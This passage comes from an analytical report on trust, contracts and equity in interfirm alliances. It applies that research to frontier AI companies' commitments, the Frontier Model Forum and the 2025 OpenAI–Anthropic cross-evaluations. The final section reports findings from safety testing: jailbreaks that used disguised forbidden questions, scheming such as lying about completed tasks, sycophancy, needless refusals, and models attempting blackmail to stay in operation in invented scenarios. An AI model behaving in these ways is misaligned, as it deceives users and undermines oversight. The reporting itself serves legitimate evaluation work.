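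High trust made the assemblers more likely to choose a less formal arrangement. It also improved performance whichever arrangement they chose, and it somewhat reduced conflict. To estimate the effect on performance, Gulati and Nickerson used a switching regression, which models the choice of arrangement together with performance under each one. This corrects for the fact that firms do not choose at random. For example, an assembler may make the most difficult parts itself, and a comparison of averages would then make in-house production look worse than it is.

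Gulati and Nickerson conclude that trust substitutes for formal governance when firms choose an arrangement, but complements it in its effect on performance. Both results can occur together. Suppose that firms are choosing between a contract and a joint venture, and that trust cuts the expected losses from misconduct by 60% under either form.

| Expected cost ($ million) | Strangers | Partners who trust each other |
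|---|---|---|
| Contract: losses from misconduct | 20 | 8 |
| Joint venture: losses from misconduct | 5 | 2 |
| Joint venture: extra running costs | 10 | 10 |
| Joint venture: total | 15 | 12 |

Partners who trust each other choose a contract, while strangers choose a joint venture, so trust replaces equity. Trust also saves $12 million under a contract and $3 million under a joint venture. A researcher would find that firms with more trust in their partners used less equity and that, among firms using the same form, those with more trust had better results.

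In the stricter sense, though, complements make each other more valuable, and that doesn't happen in this example. The joint venture prevents $15 million of losses between strangers but only $6 million between partners who trust each other. Trust is still useful to firms that have a joint venture, but it makes the joint venture less useful to them.

Trust and equity would be true complements only if the board worked better because its members trusted each other. If the directors spoke openly about delays and this saved a further $5 million, the joint venture would cost the trusting partners $7 million in total. They would lose $8 million with a contract, so they would keep the joint venture. Trust is therefore more likely to reduce the use of equity when a board exists to catch cheating than when it exists to coordinate difficult work.

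Gulati and Nickerson provide the most direct evidence that trust itself, and not just a shared past, leads firms to choose less formal governance. But they studied whether assemblers made a part, obtained it through an alliance or bought it, which differs from the choice between an equity alliance and a contractual one. An assembler that makes a part owns the whole operation. In Gulati and Sytch's survey of the same industry, an alliance meant a fairly long-term, open-ended contract that did not require shared ownership, while buying meant short contracts and competitive bids. If Gulati and Nickerson used similar categories, their results show that trust can make a company more willing to use an outside supplier or to do without a long commitment, but not that trust would lead it to forgo an equity stake in a joint venture. The two studies also share an author and a setting, so they are not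 fully independent.

Shared ownership may also produce trust, which would make it hard to see trust replacing ownership in a survey. In *The Determinants of Trust in Supplier-Automaker Relationships*, Dyer and Chu studied 453 relationships in the United States, Japan and Korea and found that stock ownership did not help explain trust in any of the three countries. According to the working paper, *The Determinants of Interfirm Trust*, suppliers trusted a car maker more if it had given them assistance and had a record of continuing its relationships. Such a record is different from a long history, because a manufacturer can buy from the same supplier for twenty years and threaten to leave every year. A record of continuity may also raise trust for purely calculative reasons, because it makes future orders more likely.

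### Whether contracts and trust go together

Cao and Lumineau (2015), in *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. On average, greater use of contracts went with more trust and with stronger relational norms, the informal rules that partners expect each other to follow. This is the opposite of what one might expect if trust makes formal governance less necessary. Contracts, trust and norms together also went with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism.

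Cao and Lumineau regard this correlation as strong evidence that contracts and trust are complements. Managers also told Mayer and Argyres that a detailed contract made them trust the other company more, which is consistent with this view. But contracts and trust could be correlated without either affecting the other. For example, a company may send its best lawyers and most reliable managers to an important project rather than a trivial one, giving the important project both a longer contract and more trust. The company might still shorten that project's contract if trust rose further.

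The connection also varied with the legal and social environment, the type and length of the relationship, and how researchers measured the contract. The last is a reason for caution because Poppo and Zenger's much-cited result relied on a single question about customised contracts. A manager's impression that a contract is thorough may partly reflect satisfaction with the partner.

This result is compatible with Gulati and Nickerson's, which concerns whether a company makes what it needs, buys it or forms an alliance, rather than how it writes its contracts. Trust, like a shared past, could be associated with both less equity and more detailed contracts.

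### When a contract hides a partner's character

Some contract clauses may prevent trust from forming. In 2002, Malhotra and Murnighan examined whether binding contracts have this effect, using laboratory experiments, in which a researcher can vary the contract directly. As Gulati and Sytch describe the mechanism, people attribute a partner's good conduct to the contract, so they do not become more confident in the partner's integrity or goodwill.

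This need not be a mistake. In the earlier example of learning, three alliances without trouble raised the probability that a partner was reliable from 70% to 95%. Suppose a contract with heavy penalties makes the unreliable partners behave well 90% of the time instead of half the time. About 22 of the 30 unreliable partners in every 100 would then get through three alliances without trouble, and the probability would rise only to 76%. If the firm then dropped the penalties with $100 million at stake, its expected loss would be about $12 million, compared with $2.5 million if it had seen the same record without them. The firm would be protected while the contract was in force but would learn little about whether it could do without one.

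A joint venture's board could have the same effect, but the laboratory result may not carry over to companies. Experiments are good at isolating a cause, which is hard to do with real companies because nobody could randomly assign them to ten years of joint ownership. But a participant judging a stranger can't interview the other side's engineers or recall earlier projects together, as a company might, so the contract may affect the participant's judgement more than it would affect a company's.

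A contract's effect on trust probably depends on the type of clause. Lumineau's theoretical article *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* separates the parts of a contract that control a partner from those that coordinate the work. A penalty gives a partner a reason to behave well that is unrelated to its character, whereas a schedule of meetings gives no such reason and may make good conduct easier to recognise.

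*Competition, formal governance and trust in alliances* analysed 31,662 choices from another laboratory experiment, which simulated 1,009 alliances, some with termination clauses. Trust complemented these clauses in making alliances succeed, especially when the partners were also strong competitors. Both building trust in the early rounds and repairing it later mattered. The result is compatible with the idea that binding contracts hide a partner's character. A termination clause does not force partners to behave well while they remain in the alliance, so good behaviour still reveals something about them. The experiment did not test shared ownership, which usually makes leaving harder.

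### Contracts that nobody plans to enforce

Hadfield and Bozovic (2016), in *Scaffolding*, found a use for formal contracts that involves neither penalties nor courts. They interviewed people, mostly senior executives, at 30 California businesses, in interviews lasting 45 minutes to two and a half hours. They asked the 18 businesses that considered themselves innovative about an outside relationship that was important to their innovation, and the other 12 about one that was important to the business in general.

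The twelve respondents answered much as Macaulay's manufacturers had fifty years earlier. They wrote few formal contracts, rarely looked at them, and settled problems by the customs of their trade. A maker of shopping bags, for example, said that a customer who ordered the wrong thing had to accept it. In clothing, the manufacturer bore the loss if it had failed to double-check the order.

The innovative businesses also avoided the courts, which they thought too slow and expensive, and relied on reputation and the threat of ending the relationship. Yet they spent heavily on drafting contracts and consulted them often. One electronics executive said "I cite contracts all the time", but also said that "neither party has any intent to use this contract", meaning in court. An advertising agency recorded each change its client asked for as an addendum to the original agreement.

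Hadfield and Bozovic argue that a new kind of project has no customs to settle what counts as a breach. For example, a chip designer might deliver a prototype that runs at 80% of the intended speed. The designer considers this normal for a first version, but its partner considers it a failure and cancels the next order. The designer sees the cancellation as unprovoked and retaliates. If the contract had required the first version to reach 90%, both would have known that the designer had fallen short, and the partner could have threatened to leave without seeming to cheat. Where the contract is unclear, lawyers can supply a shared way of interpreting it. Hadfield and Bozovic call this use of contracts "scaffolding" because the formal document supports informal enforcement.

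On this account, a detailed contract and the prospect of future business each make the other more effective, because the threat of ending a relationship works better when both sides agree on what would justify ending it. That could explain why partners who trust each other still write detailed technical plans. A contract might also serve one of a board's functions, which is to settle what counts as adequate work.

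We cannot conclude from the interviews that firms make this exchange. Some of the innovative businesses described relationships with joint venture partners, with whom they may have had shared ownership as well as a contract. Hadfield and Bozovic also did not compare past partners with new ones. The twelve businesses that did not consider themselves innovative were all small, while the innovative ones had between 10 and 75,000 employees, so size may account for part of the difference. Because the researchers found some of their subjects through personal contacts, the numbers are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

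Innovative firms may also want formal contracts to protect their technical secrets. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* reports that companies in highly innovative markets use more formal contracts as they become better connected. The usual theory predicts the opposite, because a well-connected company that cheats will soon get a bad reputation. But the connections that spread news of cheating can also spread technical secrets. Two chip designers with many partners in common might therefore have good reason to trust each other's honesty and still need strong protection for their designs.

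## How alliances between repeat partners turn out

Firms that trust a partner may choose a lighter safeguard and later regret it. To judge whether prior alliances can replace equity, we therefore need to know how the new alliances turn out. The most useful comparison would be between repeat partners who rely on a contract and first-time partners who form a joint venture for an equally risky project. If prior alliances can fully replace equity, the repeat partners should do no worse.

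Researchers have mostly compared alliances between past partners with alliances between new ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because a shared past can affect results in ways unrelated to safeguards. For example, engineers who know each other's methods may work faster, but they may also have less left to teach each other. The results, good or bad, therefore do not prove whether past partners can safely drop equity.

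### Whether a shared past helps more without equity

Zollo, Reuer and Singh (2002), in *Interorganizational Routines and Performance in Strategic Alliances*, surveyed 81 biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies about 145 agreements, asking whether each had added to the company's knowledge, created opportunities for growth and met its strategic aims. They compared the effects of experience with the same partner, with the same technology, and with alliances in general. Only experience with the same partner improved results, and it helped more when the alliance involved no equity.

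We would expect this if equity and a shared past prevent some of the same losses. In the earlier example, trust saved $12 million under the contract but only $3 million under the joint venture, because the joint venture had already prevented most of the losses.

A shared past could help alliances without equity more than those with it, yet still be a poor replacement for equity. Suppose strangers rate their alliances 4.0 out of 5 with equity and 3.0 without, and a shared past adds 0.2 points with equity and 0.6 without. Past partners with only a contract would then rate theirs 3.6, below the 4.0 from strangers with equity.

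Zollo and colleagues attribute their result to the routines two firms develop over repeated alliances. A joint venture has managers who can decide who does what, so routines matter more in alliances without one. If this is right, past partners did well because they coordinated better, and the study offers little evidence on whether they were less likely to cheat.

Frankort (2013), in *Open Innovation Norms and Knowledge Transfer in Interfirm Technology Alliances*, suggests that a different informal safeguard, a norm of collaboration, may have narrowed the gap between contracts and joint ventures. Among pairs of firms in the US information technology industry from 1980 to 1999, joint ventures tended to transfer more knowledge between partners than contracts did, but contracts caught up somewhat as alliances became more common in the industry. Frankort argues that the norm developed over this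 period and made firms more concerned about their reputation and easier to monitor.

The change was concentrated in alliances between two firms, and in software and microelectronics. It suggests that informal pressure can make a contract work more like a joint venture. But the pressure came from the whole industry rather than from two firms' history with each other. Firms may also have become better at writing contracts as alliances spread.

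### Share prices, profits and satisfaction

Gulati, Lavie and Singh (2009), in *The Nature of Partnering Experience and the Gains from Alliances*, used abnormal share returns to study 628 joint ventures that large US companies formed between 1987 and 1996. An abnormal return is the part of a share's rise or fall that movements in the wider market do not explain. If a company's shares rose 1% on a day when the market's fall implied a 1% drop, the abnormal return would be 2%.

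Gulati and colleagues found that investors reacted more favourably to joint venture announcements when the partners had worked together before. They had expected experience with the same partner to be worth more than general alliance experience, but only under certain conditions. Announcement returns measure what investors expect from a venture, not how it turns out. Since every alliance in the sample was a joint venture, the study also cannot show how past partners would have done without a joint venture. An earlier study of 158 electronics joint ventures (Park and Kim, 1997) also used abnormal returns but found that investors reacted less favourably to past partners.

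Goerzen (2007), in *Alliance networks and firm performance*, studied the equity alliances of 580 Japanese multinationals. Companies more inclined to return to the same partners had worse economic results, especially where technology was uncertain. These results describe whole companies, so they do not show that the repeat alliances themselves did badly. A declining company might also return to old partners because it has trouble attracting new ones.

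All the alliances in Goerzen's study involved equity, so lighter safeguards can't explain the result. The expense of joint ventures that past partners didn't need can't explain it either, because companies that chose new partners also paid for shared ownership. If returning to old partners did harm these companies, it must have been for some other reason.

Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal list 14 studies of past ties and performance, including these four, in a table grouped by how the studies measured success. Nine found that past ties improved results, three found no clear effect, and two found that past ties worsened results.

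| Measure of success | Better with past ties | No clear difference | Worse with past ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the relationship | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventions and patents | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share-price reaction | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Duration, or completion of a drug project | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Company's financial results | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nine favourable studies provide weaker support than it first appears. Three of them did not examine alliances between firms: two studied companies that acquired a former partner, and one studied joint patents between universities and businesses. Four measured success by managers' satisfaction, and managers who like an old partner may rate the alliance generously.

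Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal point out that most of the unfavourable or unclear results come from industries where companies need new ideas, such as biotechnology and electronics. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zollo and colleagues found favourable results in biotechnology. A study of 2,952 alliances in the closely related pharmaceutical industry also found that past partners produced more joint inventions (Kim and Song, 2007).

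Trust may be a result of success rather than a cause of it. Mohr and Puck (2013) tested both directions in joint ventures and found that good performance increased trust but that trust had no significant effect on performance. Gulati and Nickerson, by contrast, found that trust improved performance whether car makers made a part, bought it or formed an alliance.

### The costs of familiar partners

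The sociologist Brian Uzzi described a "paradox of embeddedness", in which the close ties that help firms cooperate also make them less able to adapt. One reason is that a familiar partner has less new information to offer. A chip designer that has learned over three alliances how its partner makes memory will probably learn less from a fourth. Firms seem to take this into account. Two studies, one of industrial companies and one of US investment banks, found that past alliances between two partners at first made another more likely, but that the likelihood fell once the partners had formed many.

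Returning to an old partner can also mean missing a better one. This matters most when technology is changing quickly, since the best partner for the next project may be a company that did not exist during the last one. That would fit Goerzen's finding that repeat partnerships were associated with especially poor results where technology was uncertain. Managers may underestimate what they are missing because a new partner's risks are easier to imagine than its benefits.

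A third cost is complacency. As Lumineau and Oxley (2008) note in *Working Together and Working It Out*, people who value their personal ties with a supplier may overlook its poor work when they award the next contract. Relational trust could make this worse because a manager who feels loyal to a partner might keep it after its work declines, while one who thinks only about future profit would replace it.

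Adding equity to an alliance with an old partner by forming a joint venture would do little to prevent any of these problems, so they are reasons to look for a new partner instead.

Familiarity can also increase the risk that a partner will take a firm's technology. Companies that have learned to work together absorb each other's knowledge more easily, including knowledge the other side did not mean to share. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal cite a 2013 study in which investments in intangible assets made alliances less effective when the risk of leaks was high. If trust halved the chance that a partner would misuse what it learned, but closer contact doubled the value of what it could take, the expected loss would be the same as with a stranger, and the firm would have as much reason to want a board seat.

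### Disputes that reached lawyers

Partners with a good relationship should find it easier to settle a serious dispute without going to court. Lumineau and Oxley (2012), in *Let's Work It Out (or We'll See You in Court)*, studied disputes between buyers and suppliers that were serious enough to involve lawyers. Their 2008 draft covers 102 disputes over supply and distribution contracts, all from the files of one European law firm. They recorded whether the parties settled privately (through negotiation, mediation or arbitration) or a court decided the case.

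| History between the firms | Disputes | Settled privately |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier dealings | 69 | 42% |
| Any earlier dealings | 33 | 36% |
| Good earlier dealings | 17 | 59% |
| Bad earlier dealings | 13 | 8% |

In the remaining three cases, the files mentioned earlier dealings without describing how they had gone.

Lumineau and Oxley found that having worked together before made no clear difference on its own to whether firms settled a dispute privately. A good history, however, made private settlement much more likely, even after allowing for the contract's terms and value, among other things. They counted a history as good if the files described the partner as flexible, helpful or committed to joint solutions. Their estimates imply that a dispute with a 42% chance of private settlement between strangers would have roughly an 80% chance between firms with a good history.

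The adjusted difference is larger than the one in the table partly because of contracts with a fixed end date. Disputes under these contracts were more likely to end in a private settlement, other things being equal, but firms with a good history were less likely to have such a contract.

Only one of the 13 disputes between firms with a bad history ended in a private settlement. Lumineau and Oxley had considered that firms that had invested heavily in their relationship might settle more often than strangers, because they wanted to preserve it, or less often, because they felt betrayed. The figures weakly support the second possibility. The difference from strangers was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis, and only at the lenient 10% level.

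A simple count of past ties doesn't distinguish good histories from bad ones. Thirteen companies had signed a new contract with a partner they had found difficult. Some may have had no better supplier or needed technology that only this partner could provide. A sample of disputes will include more bad relationships than usual, but these cases show that firms don't always drop a partner that has treated them badly.

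The descriptions of the companies' earlier dealings may be unreliable because they come from documents written as the dispute began, when a company expecting to go to court might describe even ordinary dealings harshly. The two sides usually agreed about their history, which makes this less of a concern. The study also leaves out every disagreement that managers settled without lawyers. If repeat partners settle more of their minor disputes this way, their disputes in the files would be unusually serious, and the study would understate how much a good history helps.

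Lumineau and Oxley found no significant difference in contractual detail between past partners and new ones. Firms with a good history had more control clauses, such as penalties and audit rights, once the analysis accounted for other contract features. They may have been willing to settle because they trusted each other, but they kept their formal protection.

Private settlement was also more likely when the contract contained more detail on how to coordinate the work, such as who was responsible for what. This fits Hadfield and Bozovic's argument that a formal contract can help firms resolve problems without going to court.

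### Which assets suit which safeguards

The value of a close working relationship may depend on what the partners contribute. Hoetker and Mellewigt (2004), in *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms*, asked 83 German telecommunications companies about their most important alliance. They distinguished physical assets, such as network infrastructure and buildings, from knowledge, such as how to run a network or a billing system. (They also counted licences, capital and brand names as physical.)

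Hoetker and Mellewigt then asked how much each alliance used relational and formal governance. Relational governance included steering committees, project groups and meetings between senior managers. Formal governance included business plans, regular reports and agreed service levels. They expected relational governance to suit knowledge, which is hard to specify in a contract, and formal governance to suit physical assets.

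Companies did choose governance in this way. Relational governance also went with better results when an alliance involved a lot of knowledge, and with worse results when it involved many physical assets. All the measures used five-point scales, so the estimates can be put in terms of one extra point of relational governance:

| Knowledge score | Physical asset score | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
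| 3 | 2 | +0.5 points |
| 2.8 (average) | 2.6 (average) | +0.1 points |
| 2 | 3 | −0.6 points |

Committees and meetings take up expensive staff time, which is a waste if a simple contract would do. Close partners may also give each other second chances or accept unexpected cost increases, which weakens the incentive to perform well. Formal governance had no clear effect on overall results for either kind of asset.

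The estimates are imprecise because they come from 73 alliances, and most alliances with a lot of knowledge also had many physical assets, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The harmful effect with physical assets is significant only by a lenient test.

Hoetker and Mellewigt also asked how well each company had known its partner before the alliance. Companies that had known their partner well did not rely significantly less on formal governance or significantly more on relational governance, and their alliances did not perform significantly better. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result does not support the claim that familiarity replaces formal safeguards.

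The study did not compare joint ventures with contracts. A joint venture combines formal control, through its board and accounts, with the close contact between shared staff that seems to help with knowledge. Two chip designers that drop a joint venture because they trust each other may therefore need to replace the contact as well as the control, for example with a joint project team.

Hoetker and Mellewigt suggest that firms begin with alliances based on physical assets and share more knowledge once they have built trust. The advice is sensible, but the survey did not test it because each company described only one alliance.

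### When firms choose their own safeguards

All these comparisons are limited, like the studies of equity use, because firms do not choose their safeguards at random. If past partners use contracts instead of equity mainly for projects they expect to go smoothly, those alliances may do well even if having worked together before offers no protection.

Managers' attitudes can also distort the results. Hoetker and Mellewigt give the example of a company with great faith in contracts, which uses many formal controls and is disappointed when they fall short of its high expectations. A researcher would find that more formal control went with lower ratings, although the controls had done no harm. To reduce this problem, Hoetker and Mellewigt replaced the amount of governance each company used with the amount predicted from the alliance's observable features.

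According to Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal, most studies of past ties and performance make no such correction. So even if past partners who used contracts did as well as strangers who formed joint ventures, another pair of past partners could not conclude that it was safe to drop equity. They would first need to know that their own project was no riskier than the projects run under contracts.

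## Joint commitments, forums and evaluation exchanges among frontier AI developers

Most of the firms in these studies made chips, drugs, car parts or telecommunications equipment. Whether the findings apply to companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, depends on what those companies have done together. Outside commercial deals, they have made safety promises to governments, founded an industry body, and shared information about threats to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. In alliance research, a shared past matters because each firm had to rely on the other, but most of these ties between AI companies required very little reliance.

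### Promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the US government on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). On 12 September, the White House announced that Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability had joined them (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

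The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) contains eight promises by AI companies. Among other things, each company would test major new models for dangerous capabilities, publish reports on their limitations, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model. Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than the company's best at the time. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

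Only the second promise dealt with how the companies would treat each other. They agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but no company had to give a rival any specific information. In the promise on model weights, by contrast, each company agreed to restrict access even among its own staff.

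The text has no penalty for breaking a promise. If Google had skipped its safety tests, OpenAI would have had no claim against it, because Google had not promised OpenAI anything. The companies also handed nothing over to each other, so none had a chance to misuse a partner's technology. They have kept the promises unevenly, but even a perfect record of keeping promises to the public would not show how a company treats a partner whose secrets it holds.

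### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the first White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. In their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised safety research, shared best practices, and secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information. They planned to focus their first year of research on a public library of tests for frontier models.

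The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board with one representative from each of the six companies. Most of the representatives work on policy or public affairs. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. Neither xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any Chinese developer had a seat on the board.

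The founders of the Forum created an executive board, with a seat for each company, to lead the Forum's own work. Their announcement gave the board no authority over the models that members build. In SICPA and Flex Products' joint venture, by contrast, either parent could block a project it thought harmful. Unlike a stake in a joint venture, Forum membership also gives a company no share of profits that would fall if it behaved badly.

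The Forum has workstreams on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and companies' published safety frameworks. In November 2026 it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The scale takes into account what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A member might leave most of this work to the others, but it would then learn little more from the published results than an outsider could.

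### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names 16 organisations, including all six members of the Forum as well as xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government had added others to the list by February 2025.

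Each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of risk the organisation would consider intolerable. An organisation might decide, for example, that it could not accept a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. It would then test its models for that ability and add safeguards where necessary. Each organisation also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not bring the risk below the threshold.

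This promise is more demanding than any in the White House text, but each company sets its own thresholds, though it should take advice from trusted outsiders such as its government. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken its commitment. The signatories agreed only to "work toward" sharing information, and they could leave sensitive commercial details out of their public reports if disclosure would cause harm disproportionate to its benefit.

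The Seoul text has no penalty either, and no company's promise depends on what the others do. If one signatory released a model above its own threshold, the others would still have the same obligations, whereas a partner in a relational contract could respond to a breach by no longer cooperating. A company that held back a model might lose customers to a less careful rival, but the rival would not be misusing anything the company had entrusted to it.

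### The information-sharing agreement

The companies took a larger risk in March 2025, when every Forum member signed an information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information members may share. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical misuse of each.

| Kind of information | Examples | How a rival could misuse it |
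|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | Exploit or publicise a flaw before the company has fixed it |
| Threats | Likely attackers and their methods | Learn where the company's security is weak |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously | Work out how advanced the company's models are |

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and set up legal protections. It also tried out a less risky form of sharing by briefing members on work that one of them had published. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

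By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum said its procedures protected intellectual property and complied with antitrust law.

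The update does not break the contributions down by company, so an outsider could not tell if a member took the others' jailbreaks and offered few of its own. Partners in research alliances worry about this kind of free riding. The Forum's announcements also mention no penalty for withholding or misusing information, though the agreement itself may contain one.

Some of the sharing targets a common opponent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of another company's model. It is much cheaper than starting from nothing, and the three companies' terms of service forbid rivals to do it. Each company has a reason to contribute because all three gain from catching a Chinese competitor that copies them.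 But a company that explains how it detects copying also shows the other two how to avoid detection.

The Forum planned to try sharing information with frontier AI companies outside its membership. Its May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. Some companies may not see the law as an obstacle. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on certain threats, including loss of control over AI systems.

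### The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

#### What access each company gave

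Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters that would have blocked the tests. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the companies did this by granting special access through an API, which lets software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. OpenAI says it accessed the Claude models through a public API. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic lifted some restrictions on its ordinary service.

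This is much less access than partners in a joint venture usually have. A tester can see how a model behaves, but does not receive its weights or learn how the other company trained it. Neither company tested the other's unreleased models. GPT-5 came out in early August, too late for Anthropic to include it.

Some of Anthropic's tests relied on writing the opening words of a model's answer and letting the model continue. OpenAI's API does not offer this to outside users, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

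#### What the tests found

The summary is the source for Anthropic's results in the table, and OpenAI's report for the rest.

| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more false answers |
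| Scheming, such as lying about a finished task | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least; almost no difference between the companies |
| Helping with drug synthesis, bioweapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Blackmailing someone to stay in operation | Anthropic | Every model attempted it in some invented scenarios |

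For the main jailbreak test, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. One of the simplest disguises, asking how people did something harmful in the past, worked on the Claude models more often than on o3. In the scheming tests, OpenAI ran each model through 13 invented situations 100 times each. In one, the model could gain access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor not to use it, and OpenAI checked whether it kept the promise.

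The 70% figure needs context. The Claude models gave few false answers mainly because they answered few questions. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. OpenAI also barred all the models from looking anything up, and they do far better on such questions when they can.

Anthropic used AI agents to investigate each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns. It concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, meaning that o3 more reliably behaved as its developers intended. It also found that every model was sycophantic at times. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after at first resisting them somewhat.

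These results are not a fair ranking of the two companies' models. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and the format of most of its tests may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

#### How the companies treated each other

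Both companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI on its website and Anthropic on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Anthropic also released materials from its tests for others to use. Each company received a list of its models' weaknesses from skilled outside testers, but anyone else could read it too. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests broadly confirmed OpenAI's research priorities and covered some areas that its own tests did not, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing.

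At several points, each company presented the other's models favorably when it could have made them look bad. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the main jailbreak test, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and reported that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. In a test that asked models to tutor a student without giving away the answer, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude models do not support, although including it raised o3's score above 0.98 out of 1. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model was better aligned than its own.

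OpenAI's correction of the grader's mistakes is modest evidence of good faith, because the company could probably have left them uncorrected for a while without anyone noticing. But each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so fear of retaliation could have produced the same fairness.

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff that the two events were unrelated. If so, the dispute does not count against the researchers who ran the tests. It still shows that giving a rival access is risky, because a team can use the same access for safety research or for product development. It also shows that Anthropic could penalize OpenAI without going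 to court, by ending the access.

### Whether the companies repeated the exercise

Both sides said they wanted to continue such work. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told Zeff that the company hoped to do it more regularly. Carlini also wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude, and both Carlini and Zaremba hoped other developers would join in.

It is unclear whether a second exchange has taken place. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran a new round of simulations on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Anthropic, 2026). A company can test a rival's released models as an ordinary customer, so this does not show that the others cooperated or tested Claude in return. In September, Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The report of his remarks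 does not mention new tests of each other's models, but the companies could have arranged some without announcing them.

Other joint activity in 2026 looks more like the earlier promises. In August, Axios reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

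### Which ties resemble earlier alliances

Counting every joint announcement as a prior tie would greatly overstate how well these companies know each other. The 16 original signatories in Seoul form 120 pairs, including xAI and Zhipu, which could both sign without having exchanged anything. The six members of the Forum form 15 pairs. García Canal and colleagues studied only two-firm alliances because ties are difficult to count in larger groups.

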